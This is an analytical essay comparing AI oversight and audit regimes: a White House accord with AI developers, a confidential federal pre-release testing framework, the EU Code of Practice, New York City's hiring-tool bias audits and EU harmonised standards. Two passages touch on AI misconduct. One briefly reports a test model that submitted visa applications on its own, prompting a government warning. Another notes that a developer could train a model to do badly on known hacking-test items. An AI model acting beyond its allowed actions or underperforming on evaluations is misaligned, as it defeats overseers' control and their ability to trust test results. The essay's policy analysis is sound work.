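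A serious accident could ruin a developer, so self-interest gives companies a reason to avoid accidents that people would trace back to them. It gives them a weaker reason to pay for an auditor who might delay a profitable release. It's also hard to see how the companies could police each other, because under the accord each company's audit reports go to its own board, and Google has no right to read Meta's.

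### From September to December

In October a White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter and began 120 days of work, ending around 12 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and runs a working group on the accord with the national cyber director. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, as Stan (2026) notes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on several risks, including "model control and accountability". Gold (2026) gives the full list in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That same week the members warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notice of incidents or inadequate corrective action. The immediate cause was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

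Since September, the signatories' main step has been to agree on dates. On 3 December they met the task force, and each company committed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for an auditor to finish. The reporter who broke the story for Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That seems fair, because anyone can now check on 1 January 2027 whether six companies have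 hired auditors, which was impossible while the accord had no dates.

However, the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to write the minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. If an auditor starts work in early January, it will have no agreed requirements to judge the controls by, so it cannot conduct an audit in the ISO/IEC sense. If it waits until February, it will check each company against standards that company wrote for itself, so six companies could each pass while meeting six different standards.

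The auditor's task has also become vaguer. In September it was to assess whether the controls work. Under the White House statement of 3 December, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire "an external auditor to monitor model safety", without the word "independent". This may be loose drafting, since the accord has not changed. But monitoring is a continuing service to a client, and an auditor that provides it could end up reviewing its own work.

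### The confidential testing framework

Four months before the accord, the same administration had set up a separate process in which the government examines models itself. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models before release. A draft that Politico published in May set the access period at 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who said Trump put off signing the order after industry complaints, including some from Sacks. The signed order shortened the period to 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order also forbids agencies to impose licensing or "preclearance", meaning government approval before release.

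Thirty days may be long enough for testing. The EU's code gives 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of adequate time for most model evaluations. But the testers would have to start on the first day, and a company would have little time left to fix anything they found. With 90 days, it could have fixed a fault and let the government retest the model.

The order also gave agencies 60 days to create a voluntary framework for the reviews and a classified benchmarking process, which the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and then briefed companies on it. Before the briefing, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details, and that the White House would not comment on whether it would publish them. Companies outside the briefing might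 therefore have to decide whether to join the framework without being able to read it.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework. They included groups that seldom sign the same letters, from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress to the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026), which gives three main reasons. First, the government gains early access to very powerful technology, and perhaps the power to restrict it, so the public should know how it uses that access and power. Second, a framework that only the largest developers have seen puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Third, Congress is working on AI legislation without knowing what standards the administration already applies.

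Some secrecy is justified, as the signers of the letter accept. A developer that knew the questions in a test of hacking ability could train its model to do badly on them. But the government could withhold only the test items and publish the procedure, the criteria and the rules on access, as MLCommons does with AILuminate. While the framework is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the reviews compare models with fixed criteria, which would make them audits, or only measure what the models can do.

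### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act, which took effect in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable models) to evaluate them, test them adversarially and reduce the risks. It does not require outside testers, though a recital, which explains a law without adding duties, mentions independent external testing as an alternative to internal testing. The Act left the details to a code of practice, which the European Commission's AI Office was to organise. If no adequate code was ready by August 2025, the Commission could write common rules.

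Thirteen independent experts, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, chaired the four working groups that drafted the code. About a thousand people and organisations took part, including developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. Developers also had workshops with the chairs just for them, and two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the largest companies a privileged position.

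The use of external evaluators was among the disputed points. The first draft called for independent expert assessment in general terms and largely left companies to decide when it was appropriate. By the third draft, companies had to obtain an independent external assessment of a model's systemic risks, including model evaluations, before releasing it, unless the model could be deemed sufficiently safe.

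In the final text, qualified independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can do without them if the model is at least as safe with respect to that risk as a suitable reference model, or if the company has searched early and in earnest for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that uses no external evaluator must justify this in its report to the AI Office. After release, companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model for further study, with a similar exception for models that are safe enough.

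Trade associations and large developers, including Google and Meta, pushed for a weaker duty, arguing that the drafts went beyond what the Act required. They had a point about external evaluation, since the Act does not oblige a company to hire outside evaluators. Safety researchers and civil society groups wanted a stronger duty, because a company has an interest in the result of its own tests. The final code kept the duty, with two exceptions, but limited it to model evaluations rather than a company's whole assessment of systemic risk. The drafts show what changed, but not whose comments led to the changes.

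The exemption from external evaluation for models that are "similarly safe or safer" deserves some suspicion. The company makes the comparison, so no external evaluator is involved when the company is confident, even though an outsider is the person most likely to notice if that confidence is misplaced. The exemption does have a practical purpose, because developers release many small variants of their models and qualified evaluators are scarce. The justification sent to the AI Office should prevent abuse, but only if somebody there has the time and skill to challenge it.

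By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went far beyond the Act.

Signing the code does not exempt a developer from enforcement, but a signatory can use the code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act. Other developers must demonstrate compliance by some other adequate means and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. For general-purpose models, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and under the Act the Commission could impose them from August 2026.

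### Three texts compared

| | White House accord | June 2026 testing framework | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials | Federal agencies | Independent experts, with comments from about a thousand participants |
| What the public could see | The signed text | The order, but not the framework | Three drafts and the final text |
| Outside check | An "independent external auditor or evaluator", undefined | Government access for 30 days before release | Qualified external evaluators for each systemic risk, with two exceptions |
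| If a company stays out | No legal consequence | No legal consequence | It must prove compliance with the Act in another way |

The code is the most open and precise of the three, though even it is not a complete audit standard. It specifies who may evaluate a model and when, but gives the company much of the responsibility for deciding how much risk is acceptable. When an external evaluator measures a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, the company rather than the evaluator judges the result, using criteria it set itself within the code's limits, and the AI Office can object.

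### Do companies concede more under threat of law?

Political scientists and economists have a theory that predicts this contrast. Fritz Scharpf, who also distinguished input from output legitimacy, described negotiations that take place in the "shadow of hierarchy": the parties bargain freely, but they know that the state can impose a result if they fail. The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli worked out a formal version for pollution in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In a simplified form, let $K$ be what a law would cost the company, $p$ the probability that the law comes if talks fail, and $B$ what the company gains from signing, such as customers' trust. The company will accept voluntary terms that cost $c$ if

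$$c \le pK + B$$

Suppose that a law would cost a developer $20 million a year in audits and that signing is worth $1 million in goodwill. If the chance of a law is 5%, the developer will accept terms that cost up to $2 million, which might buy a review of documents. At 90% it will accept up to $19 million, enough for months of testing by several outside teams. (The figures are invented.)

The inequality gives only the most that a company would accept. How far below that maximum the agreement falls depends on each side's bargaining power. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a company that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will propose just enough to make legislation not worth pursuing. The accord's origin fits this model rather well, since a company wrote the first draft.

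The threat of regulation behind the accord was also weak. The June order had ruled out licensing and preclearance, so the administration had given up its most obvious alternative before the talks began. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. Some threat remained, because Congress was considering legislation, Illinois has an audit law, and the accord mentions future laws. Still, a developer had little reason to fear that refusing would bring a stricter federal rule any time soon. The companies got terms that placed little burden on them, as the theory predicts.

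In Europe the law already existed. A developer that refused to sign the code would still have had to evaluate its models and satisfy the AI Office, and if the whole process had failed, the Commission could have written the rules itself. Companies objected to external evaluators, but most then signed the code, which required them. Meta's choices also fit this explanation, since it refused to sign the code and its chief executive drafted the undemanding accord. Microsoft and Amazon are harder to explain, because both signed the code but stayed out of the accord, which would have required less of them.

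The events of late 2026 are somewhat hard to explain with this theory. Between September and December, the American signatories accepted deadlines they had not accepted before, although the White House had given no sign of a federal audit law. The pressure came from a task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, that had just publicly rebuked a developer. A government can evidently cause trouble for a company without legislation, so $p$ should perhaps stand for the probability of any state response that would harm the company.

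Comparing the two cases also doesn't isolate the effect of the threat, because they differed in other ways. Independent experts drafted the text in Brussels, while a chief executive drafted the one in Washington. The European talks lasted nine months and the American ones about a week. Either difference could explain much of the gap in precision.

An agreement can also raise or lower the threat of legislation that produced it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes the accord to mean that the United States will stick with self-regulation. If legislators reach the same view, the accord lowers $p$, and the companies have less reason to accept strict terms when they meet to write the promised standards. But the accord may equally give Congress a list of measures that six leading companies have already called reasonable, which would make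 a law easier to pass.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed both texts, so comparing what these three do under each is a better test than comparing all the signatories. If the auditors they hire by 31 December get much less access than the evaluators they use under the European code, the difference cannot be due to which companies signed.

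## How did New York City turn a hiring law into an audit test?

In November 2021 the New York City Council voted 38 to 4 for a law on AI in hiring, according to CDIA, a trade association for credit bureaus and background-check companies. The mayor neither signed nor vetoed it, so it became law a month later. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144* (2021) forbids employers to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for a year could cost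 an employer about $546,500.

The four-page law contains no test. It requires the audit to assess the tool's "disparate impact" by race, ethnicity and sex, but the Council did not define disparate impact or an independent auditor, so the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to. The department published a first draft, *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), in September, a second draft in December, and the final text, *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the following April. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2023. After receiving many comments on the first draft, the department postponed enforcement to 15 April, as JD Supra reports, and later to 5 July.

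*Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* collects the letters on the first draft and shows what each commenter wanted. The department credited public comments for its changes but didn't name any commenters, so we can only infer which letters led to which changes, though this is often easy.

### Which tools count

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In its first draft, the department limited this to three situations:

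- the employer relies on the tool's output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the output to "overrule or modify" a conclusion reached in some other way, including by a person.

The software association BSA, the US Chamber of Commerce, LinkedIn and the Partnership for New York City asked the department to strike the words "or modify". The Partnership, which represents large employers, described a tool that scores how well each CV matches a job description, for a recruiter who still reads every CV. The Partnership could not tell whether the score "modifies" the recruiter's decision. The question was reasonable, because almost any score a recruiter sees might change the decision a little.

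Civil-society groups objected that the draft was already narrower than the law. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, pointed out that an employer could use two tools, give them equal weight and have neither audited. A tool with 40% of the weight could go unaudited if another factor had just as much, while a tool with 15% could be covered if every other factor had less. The New York Civil Liberties Union and the audit firm BABL AI also warned of loopholes.

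The department struck "or modify" in December and did not restore it. If an employer gives the CV tool's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight, and the score never overrules the recruiter, the rule does not cover the tool, however many applicants it helps to reject.

One later change, however, broadened the rule's coverage. Both drafts covered only techniques refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data. Merve Hickok, a researcher on AI policy, had warned that this requirement would greatly narrow the law, and the final rule omitted it.

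The department's first draft already included the "more than any other criterion" condition, so most of the narrowing happened before any of these letters arrived. The department had taken comments in June 2022, before writing that draft. Workday, which sells hiring software, later thanked the department for seriously considering the concerns of business and technology leaders. CDT recalls that the original bill was also broader, covering the terms and conditions of employment as well as hiring and promotion.

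### In-house auditors lose their place

The first draft defined an independent auditor as anyone "not involved in using or developing" the tool, so a vendor's own compliance department could apparently qualify. BSA, Workday and the human-resources managers' association SHRM welcomed the flexibility, and CDIA and the Partnership asked the department to confirm that in-house auditors were acceptable. Workday compared such auditors to internal auditors at banks and inspectors general in government agencies.

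CDT wanted auditors to have no financial or personal conflicts of interest. BABL AI suggested borrowing from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the consultancy Resolution Economics quoted the SEC's rule that accountants are not independent if they have an employment relationship with the client "at any point during the audit". The department almost certainly borrowed from that rule in its second draft, which excluded anyone who, "at any point during the bias audit", has an employment relationship with the vendor or with an employer that uses the tool. The draft also excluded anyone with a direct or material indirect financial interest in either, and anyone who had ever helped to develop, distribute or use the tool.

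The businesses lost on this point. BABL AI and Resolution Economics stood to gain, since an employer that cannot use its own staff has to hire a firm like them. The vendor may still choose the auditor and pay the fee. The rule does not require auditors to have any training or accreditation, although TruEra, a company that tests AI models, had asked what skills they would need.

| | September 2022 | December 2022 | April 2023 |
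|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's output modifies a person's conclusion | Covered | Covered only if it overrules the conclusion or outweighs every other criterion | As in December |
| In-house auditors | Apparently allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Measure for tools that give scores | Average score | Share above the median | Share above the median |
| Very small groups | Always in the calculation | Always in the calculation | Auditor may omit the ratio for groups under 2% of the data |
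| Figures to publish | Rates and ratios | Also the source of the data | Also group sizes and the number of people of unknown race or sex |

Businesses also lost on the issue in the bottom row. BSA, LinkedIn, Workday and others wanted employers to publish only a general statement on adverse impact, and the job site Indeed wanted to keep sample sizes private. The department still required employers to publish the ratios and, in the final rule, added the sample sizes.

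### The test

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio as under the four-fifths rule. If a tool advances 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women or Asian men.

If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor finds the median score $m$ of all applicants and then the share $q_g$ of each group that scores above it. The impact ratio is

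$$r_g = \frac{q_g}{\max_h q_h}$$

The first draft used average scores, which TruEra showed could not work because rescaling the scores changes the ratio between groups. Suppose men average 0.9 and women 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a ratio of 0.56. If the vendor multiplies every score by 300 and adds 500, the averages become 770 and 650 and the ratio rises to 0.84, although everyone's rank stays the same. TruEra proposed counting how many people in each group pass a given percentile, using the 50th as an example. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, objected instead that averages ignore how widely scores vary, and suggested a standard statistical measure of the difference. The department adopted a method very close to TruEra's.

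Using the median solves the problem of scale, but it can hide a disparity if employers interview only the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1.00. If 16 of the 20 highest scorers are men and the employer interviews those 20, it interviews 16% of the men and 4% of the women. The ratio for interviews is then 0.25, which an audit of the scores under the rule would not reveal.

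Small groups cause trouble too, as the department's own worked examples happen to illustrate. In one of them, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 White men, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If the tool had selected one more of those women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The Institute for Workplace Equality had asked the department to adopt a federal convention that leaves out groups below 2% of the pool, and the final rule lets auditors do so. These 17 women are 0.7% of the 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit their ratio but would have to explain why and still publish their number and selection rate. (Anyone with a calculator could then work out the missing ratio.)

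Because the limit is a percentage, it does little for small employers. Another of the department's examples has 168 applicants, of whom four (2.4%) are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth had too, their rate would have been 100%, and that one score would have lowered every other group's ratio. The ratio for the 16 Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75, ignoring a tiny shift in the median.

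### Whose data, and which jobs

The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real people. Several employers can share one audit based on their pooled records, but any employer that has used the tool before must contribute its own data. An employer that has never used it can rely on other employers' data. The auditor may use test data if there are too few records for a "statistically significant bias audit", a phrase the department does not define. The auditor must then explain where the test data came from.

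ORCAA, the consultancy that audited HireVue's assessment, warned the department about pooling data from several employers. It split the applicants in the first worked example, where men and women have nearly equal selection rates and the ratio is 0.98, between two hypothetical firms. Firm A favoured men, with a ratio of 0.79 for women, and firm B favoured women, with a ratio of 0.84 for men, but the two biases cancelled out in the pooled figures. Pooling is practical because many employers have too few applicants for a meaningful test of their own, but the rule also allows it for employers that have enough.

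The rule does not require auditors to separate jobs either, though Hickok asked for this and others asked the department to clarify the point. An auditor who pools warehouse workers and analysts can publish 0.94 for Black applicants screened by the CV tool, leave out the 0.6 for analysts, and still comply fully.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the New York law as a case study, adds that employers may leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the choice. It also notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors working from the same spreadsheet should get the same ratios, a consistency that many AI audit standards lack, but nothing ensures that they start with the same data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the audit firm Eticas,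 collected audits done under the law while building software to automate the test. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they list data requirements and data reliability among the problems they met.

### A ratio without a pass mark

Neither the law nor the rule sets a minimum impact ratio for a tool. In the department's example with 168 applicants, the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, and the employer could post that figure and keep using the tool. New York's "bias audit" is therefore closer to an evaluation whose results the employer must publish.

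The measure comes from federal discrimination law, where it has a different purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a North Carolina power company that required a high-school diploma for all but its lowest-paid work. There, 34% of White men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, a ratio of about 0.35. The Court held that an employer may not use such a requirement unless it relates to job performance, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Court set out the steps of a case. The applicants must first show that a test selects people of different races at very different rates. The employer must then show that the test is job-related. If it does, the applicants can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer as well.

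Neither decision specified how large a difference had to be. Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and it was always a rule of thumb. The Institute for Workplace Equality's letter cites an example from the agencies' guidance in which an employer selects 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The women's selection rate is 0.67 times the men's, the same ratio as with 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, but the agencies considered the numbers in their example too small to conclude anything.

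Under federal law, a low ratio raises the question of whether the test is justified. New York adopted the calculation but did not require employers to justify a low result. Resolution Economics asked whether a ratio below 0.8 would automatically break the law or whether the employer could defend it with business reasons, and the final rule does not address this. The department could have required an explanation of any low ratio, or a significance test, without setting a pass mark. The drawbacks of a pass mark are that it would have punished employers for chance results in small groups and given vendors a number to aim for.

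The Council expressly preserved rejected applicants' right to sue under existing discrimination law. LinkedIn cited the risk of such lawsuits when it argued against publishing ratios, because the figures could look like evidence of adverse impact.

### What the test leaves out

The law requires testing only for race, ethnicity and sex. The New York Civil Liberties Union objected that the department's examples ignored age and disability. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, reported that age discrimination was the most prominent subject in readers' comments on a newspaper article she had co-written about hiring tools. An age ratio would be easy to calculate if employers recorded ages. A single ratio for disabled people would mean little, however, because a video interview that disadvantages a deaf applicant may work well for someone who uses a wheelchair.

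The test also does not cover whether a tool predicts job performance, the question that decided *Griggs*. Stoyanovich and colleagues had tested two products that infer personality from CVs and online profiles. One of them, Crystal, often produced a different personality profile when the researchers submitted the same CV as plain text instead of a PDF. A tool with such errors passes the test if they affect every group equally, as would a tool that chose candidates at random.

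The rule also excludes tools that decide who sees a job advertisement or whom a recruiter contacts, because it defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. CDT objected to this definition, while LinkedIn, which sells tools for finding candidates, welcomed it.

The department could have required more, because the law says a bias audit includes "but is not limited to" the disparate-impact test. The rule describes its calculations as a minimum, and some auditors have gone further. Lam and colleagues at BABL AI, for example, built their own criteria for New York audits. But a vendor that wants only to comply has little reason to pay for the extra work.

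### What employers published

Enforcement of the law began on 5 July 2023. Fleischer-Black searched for public audit results and asked lawyers and auditors for tips, and by September had found five companies with results (*NYC AI Audit Law*).

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports a more systematic search. In it, 155 student investigators looked at the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would and recorded whether they could find an audit report and a notice about the tool. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13.

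Each of the 95% of employers without an audit might not use such a tool, might use one that it considers outside the law's definition, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It arises from the definition, because whether the law applies depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output, which only the employer knows.

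Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Hiring tools may be that fair, but Wright and colleagues suggest employers' discretion may also explain the result. An employer that receives a ratio of 0.6 can publish it and risk a lawsuit, or it can decide that its recruiters have the final say and that the law therefore doesn't apply. The published audits are probably more favourable than audits overall, and they aren't a reliable basis for estimating how biased hiring tools are in general.

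For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the New York audits. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from vendors and employers, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each problem was, and some of the auditors would earn more under a broader law. But their account of the definition fits the drafting history and helps to explain why the students found so little. It also suggests that businesses gained more from narrowing the law's scope than they lost on independence and publication, since an employer outside the definition doesn't need an auditor and has nothing to publish.

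### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's summary, gives the main figures. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 in the same group. The department had received only two complaints in the two years, and the city correctly routed only three of the 12 test calls that the staff made to report a problem.

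The gap between one problem and 17 suggests that the department could have found many more violations under the existing law. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, and applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them. Relying on complaints works badly in that situation, because applicants are least likely to complain about employers that disclose nothing.

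The department committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the enforcement gaps in a briefing for employers. It also cited amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since that January, which require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and forbid them to use it in a discriminatory way. Stricter enforcement in New York would probably get more employers to publish their ratios, but Local Law 144 would still not require an employer with a bad ratio to stop using the tool.

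## How does the European Union turn a law into technical standards?

The European Union has private standards bodies write its technical standards, whereas in New York City a city agency wrote the test that the Council had left out of its hiring law. Companies don't have to follow the European standards, but once the European Commission has approved one, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

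Since 1985, EU legislators have regulated many products by writing "essential requirements", which state the result a product must achieve, and leaving the technical means to harmonised standards. The AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems. Most of these are systems for sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, education and biometrics, and the rest are part of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The essential requirements cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They are very general. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure.

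### From the Act to the Official Journal

In June 2021 two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. Its first standard to get all the way through the process is EN 18286, on how a provider manages quality. (The Act's "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.)

| Step | Who acts | When, for EN 18286 |
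|---|---|---|
| Standardisation request | The Commission | May 2023, revised in 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in a JTC 21 working group | Until October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies, with comments from anyone interested | From 30 October 2025 |
| Approval | CEN and CENELEC | June 2026 |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | July 2026 |
| Assessment and citation in the Official Journal | The Commission | 14 October 2026 |

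The request specifies which legal requirements the standards bodies must cover and by when. The Commission issued the first request more than a year before the final Act appeared, so the experts started work while the law's wording could still change. Drafting and voting resemble the ISO procedure, but CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft standard on logging, states that every member must adopt the finished text unchanged as its national standard.

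The Commission then decides whether the standard is good enough. It described its officials' checklist in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. It should also avoid interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably. These criteria are hard to meet together. A standard that requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy repeats the Act and leaves the choice open, while one that requires 95% arguably interprets the Act.

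If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the European Union, and the presumption of conformity begins. The presumption mainly shifts the burden of proof. If a provider followed the standard, an authority that disputes its compliance has to show what is wrong. Any other provider must describe its own solution in detail and show that it satisfies the Act.

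### Who carries out the assessment

In seven of the eight sensitive areas, including hiring, providers assess their own systems. The vendor of the CV tool would check its own quality management and technical documentation, sign a declaration that the tool complies, and attach the CE mark. New York is stricter than the EU on independence because it bars in-house auditors, but the EU requires the vendor to check far more.

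Biometrics, such as face recognition, is the exception. A provider of a biometric system may assess itself only if it has used harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, to meet the essential requirements. Otherwise it must go to a "notified body", an outside assessor that a member state has designated. AI in regulated products follows the product's assessment procedure, which for many medical devices already involves a notified body.

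Under the biometrics rule, a good standard can partly replace an outside auditor. EN 18286 is about the provider's organisation and covers almost none of the essential requirements, so a biometrics company cannot use it to avoid assessment by a notified body. Each further standard the Commission cites will bring these companies closer to being allowed to assess themselves.

### How one line of Article 17 becomes checkable

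Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have a quality management system and lists thirteen things it must include. One is a set of "examination, test and validation procedures" to be carried out before, during and after development, at a stated frequency. An assessor relying only on that text could fail a provider that had no procedures, but would have little basis for rejecting bad ones.

The version released for public enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), turns this line into several duties. The provider must write test plans that suit the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The plans must specify the test conditions so that the tests are reproducible, and must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The provider must keep written evidence of the results, its conclusions and any necessary action. Before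 the system goes on the market, the provider must also validate it by confirming that the requirements are adequate for the intended purpose.

Suppose the CV tool vendor's plan requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every racial group in every job, tested before each release. An assessor can ask for the plan, check its date, find the results and repeat the test. If the ratio for Black analyst applicants was 0.6 and the vendor released the tool without recording any action, the assessor has found a nonconformity. A plan that contains no limit or other measure is also a nonconformity.

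But the draft lets the provider choose the groups and the limit, so a plan could pool warehouse workers with analysts or set the limit at 0.5. An assessor could argue that such a limit is not "suitable", or that the provider has neglected another law, such as anti-discrimination law, and the provider could dispute this. Two assessors would probably agree on whether the provider met its own limit, but might well disagree on whether the limit was adequate.

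The draft takes its deadlines for reporting serious incidents from the Act. A provider has at most two days if the incident involves critical infrastructure, ten if somebody died, and 15 in other cases. Where the Act gives no figure, the draft mostly requires the provider to choose one and stick to it.

The draft also doesn't give applicants a firm say in the choice. In the October 2025 text, a provider "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. An example about tools to recruit or manage workers calls it "essential to consult workers" and their representatives, but examples are not binding. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* identifies the mandatory "shall" clauses as the ones a provider must meet to earn the presumption. A provider that had never spoken to a job applicant could therefore still conform. This matters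 because an annex to the draft suggests using such consultations to define which risks are acceptable, as the CV tool's limit does.

Other standards may narrow the provider's freedom. JTC 21 has been preparing separate standards on risk management, bias, dataset quality, accuracy and cybersecurity, and prEN 18286 refers to several of them. It suggests using the risk standard, prEN 18228, to set up the whole risk management system, although prEN 18228 was still a working draft at the time.

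### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

European standards bodies may adopt an international standard instead of writing their own. ISO/IEC 42001 had covered AI management since December 2023, so adopting it could have saved more than two years. The Commission considered it for Article 17 but ruled it unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system.

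ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, in practice on the organisation's goals, whereas prEN 18286 defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm here means injury to people's health, interference with their fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment.

If the CV tool wrongly rejects 200 qualified applicants a year and none of them finds out, the vendor loses no customers and faces no lawsuits, so the risk to its objectives is close to zero. The risk to applicants is considerable, since 200 people lose the chance of a job, possibly for a discriminatory reason.

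Under 42001, an organisation does have to assess how its AI affects people, so a conscientious vendor would notice the 200 applicants whichever standard it followed. But 42001 lets the organisation weigh the effects on them against its own goals. prEN 18286 instead defines "quality" as fulfilling regulatory requirements, and its drafters deliberately left out the customer expectations that ISO's general quality standard includes.

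The drafters also borrowed much from 42001. Notes in the text identify several clauses as modified from it, and a table matches most of the main headings in the two documents. A company with a 42001 certificate therefore has a head start, although 42001 has no counterpart to the required strategy for complying with regulation. On testing, the two may differ less than the Commission's verdict suggests, since both let the vendor decide how large a racial gap is acceptable.

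### Late standards and later deadlines

According to a timetable from the Council of the EU, the first request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. In February 2025, a dozen or so officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and structure, and how they fitted together. The revised request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk requirements were due to apply, so providers would have had no time to use the standards beforehand even if every one had arrived on schedule.

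In October 2025 the two organisations took exceptional measures to speed up their work. A draft that won a positive vote at the enquiry stage could go straight to publication, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*.

In its timetable, the Council attributes the difficulty to the standards' technical complexity and novelty. That is plausible, but the original deadline was also optimistic. The first request allowed 23 months, but EN 18286 took about 41 months from that request to its citation. ISO/IEC 42001 took about 40 months from start to publication.

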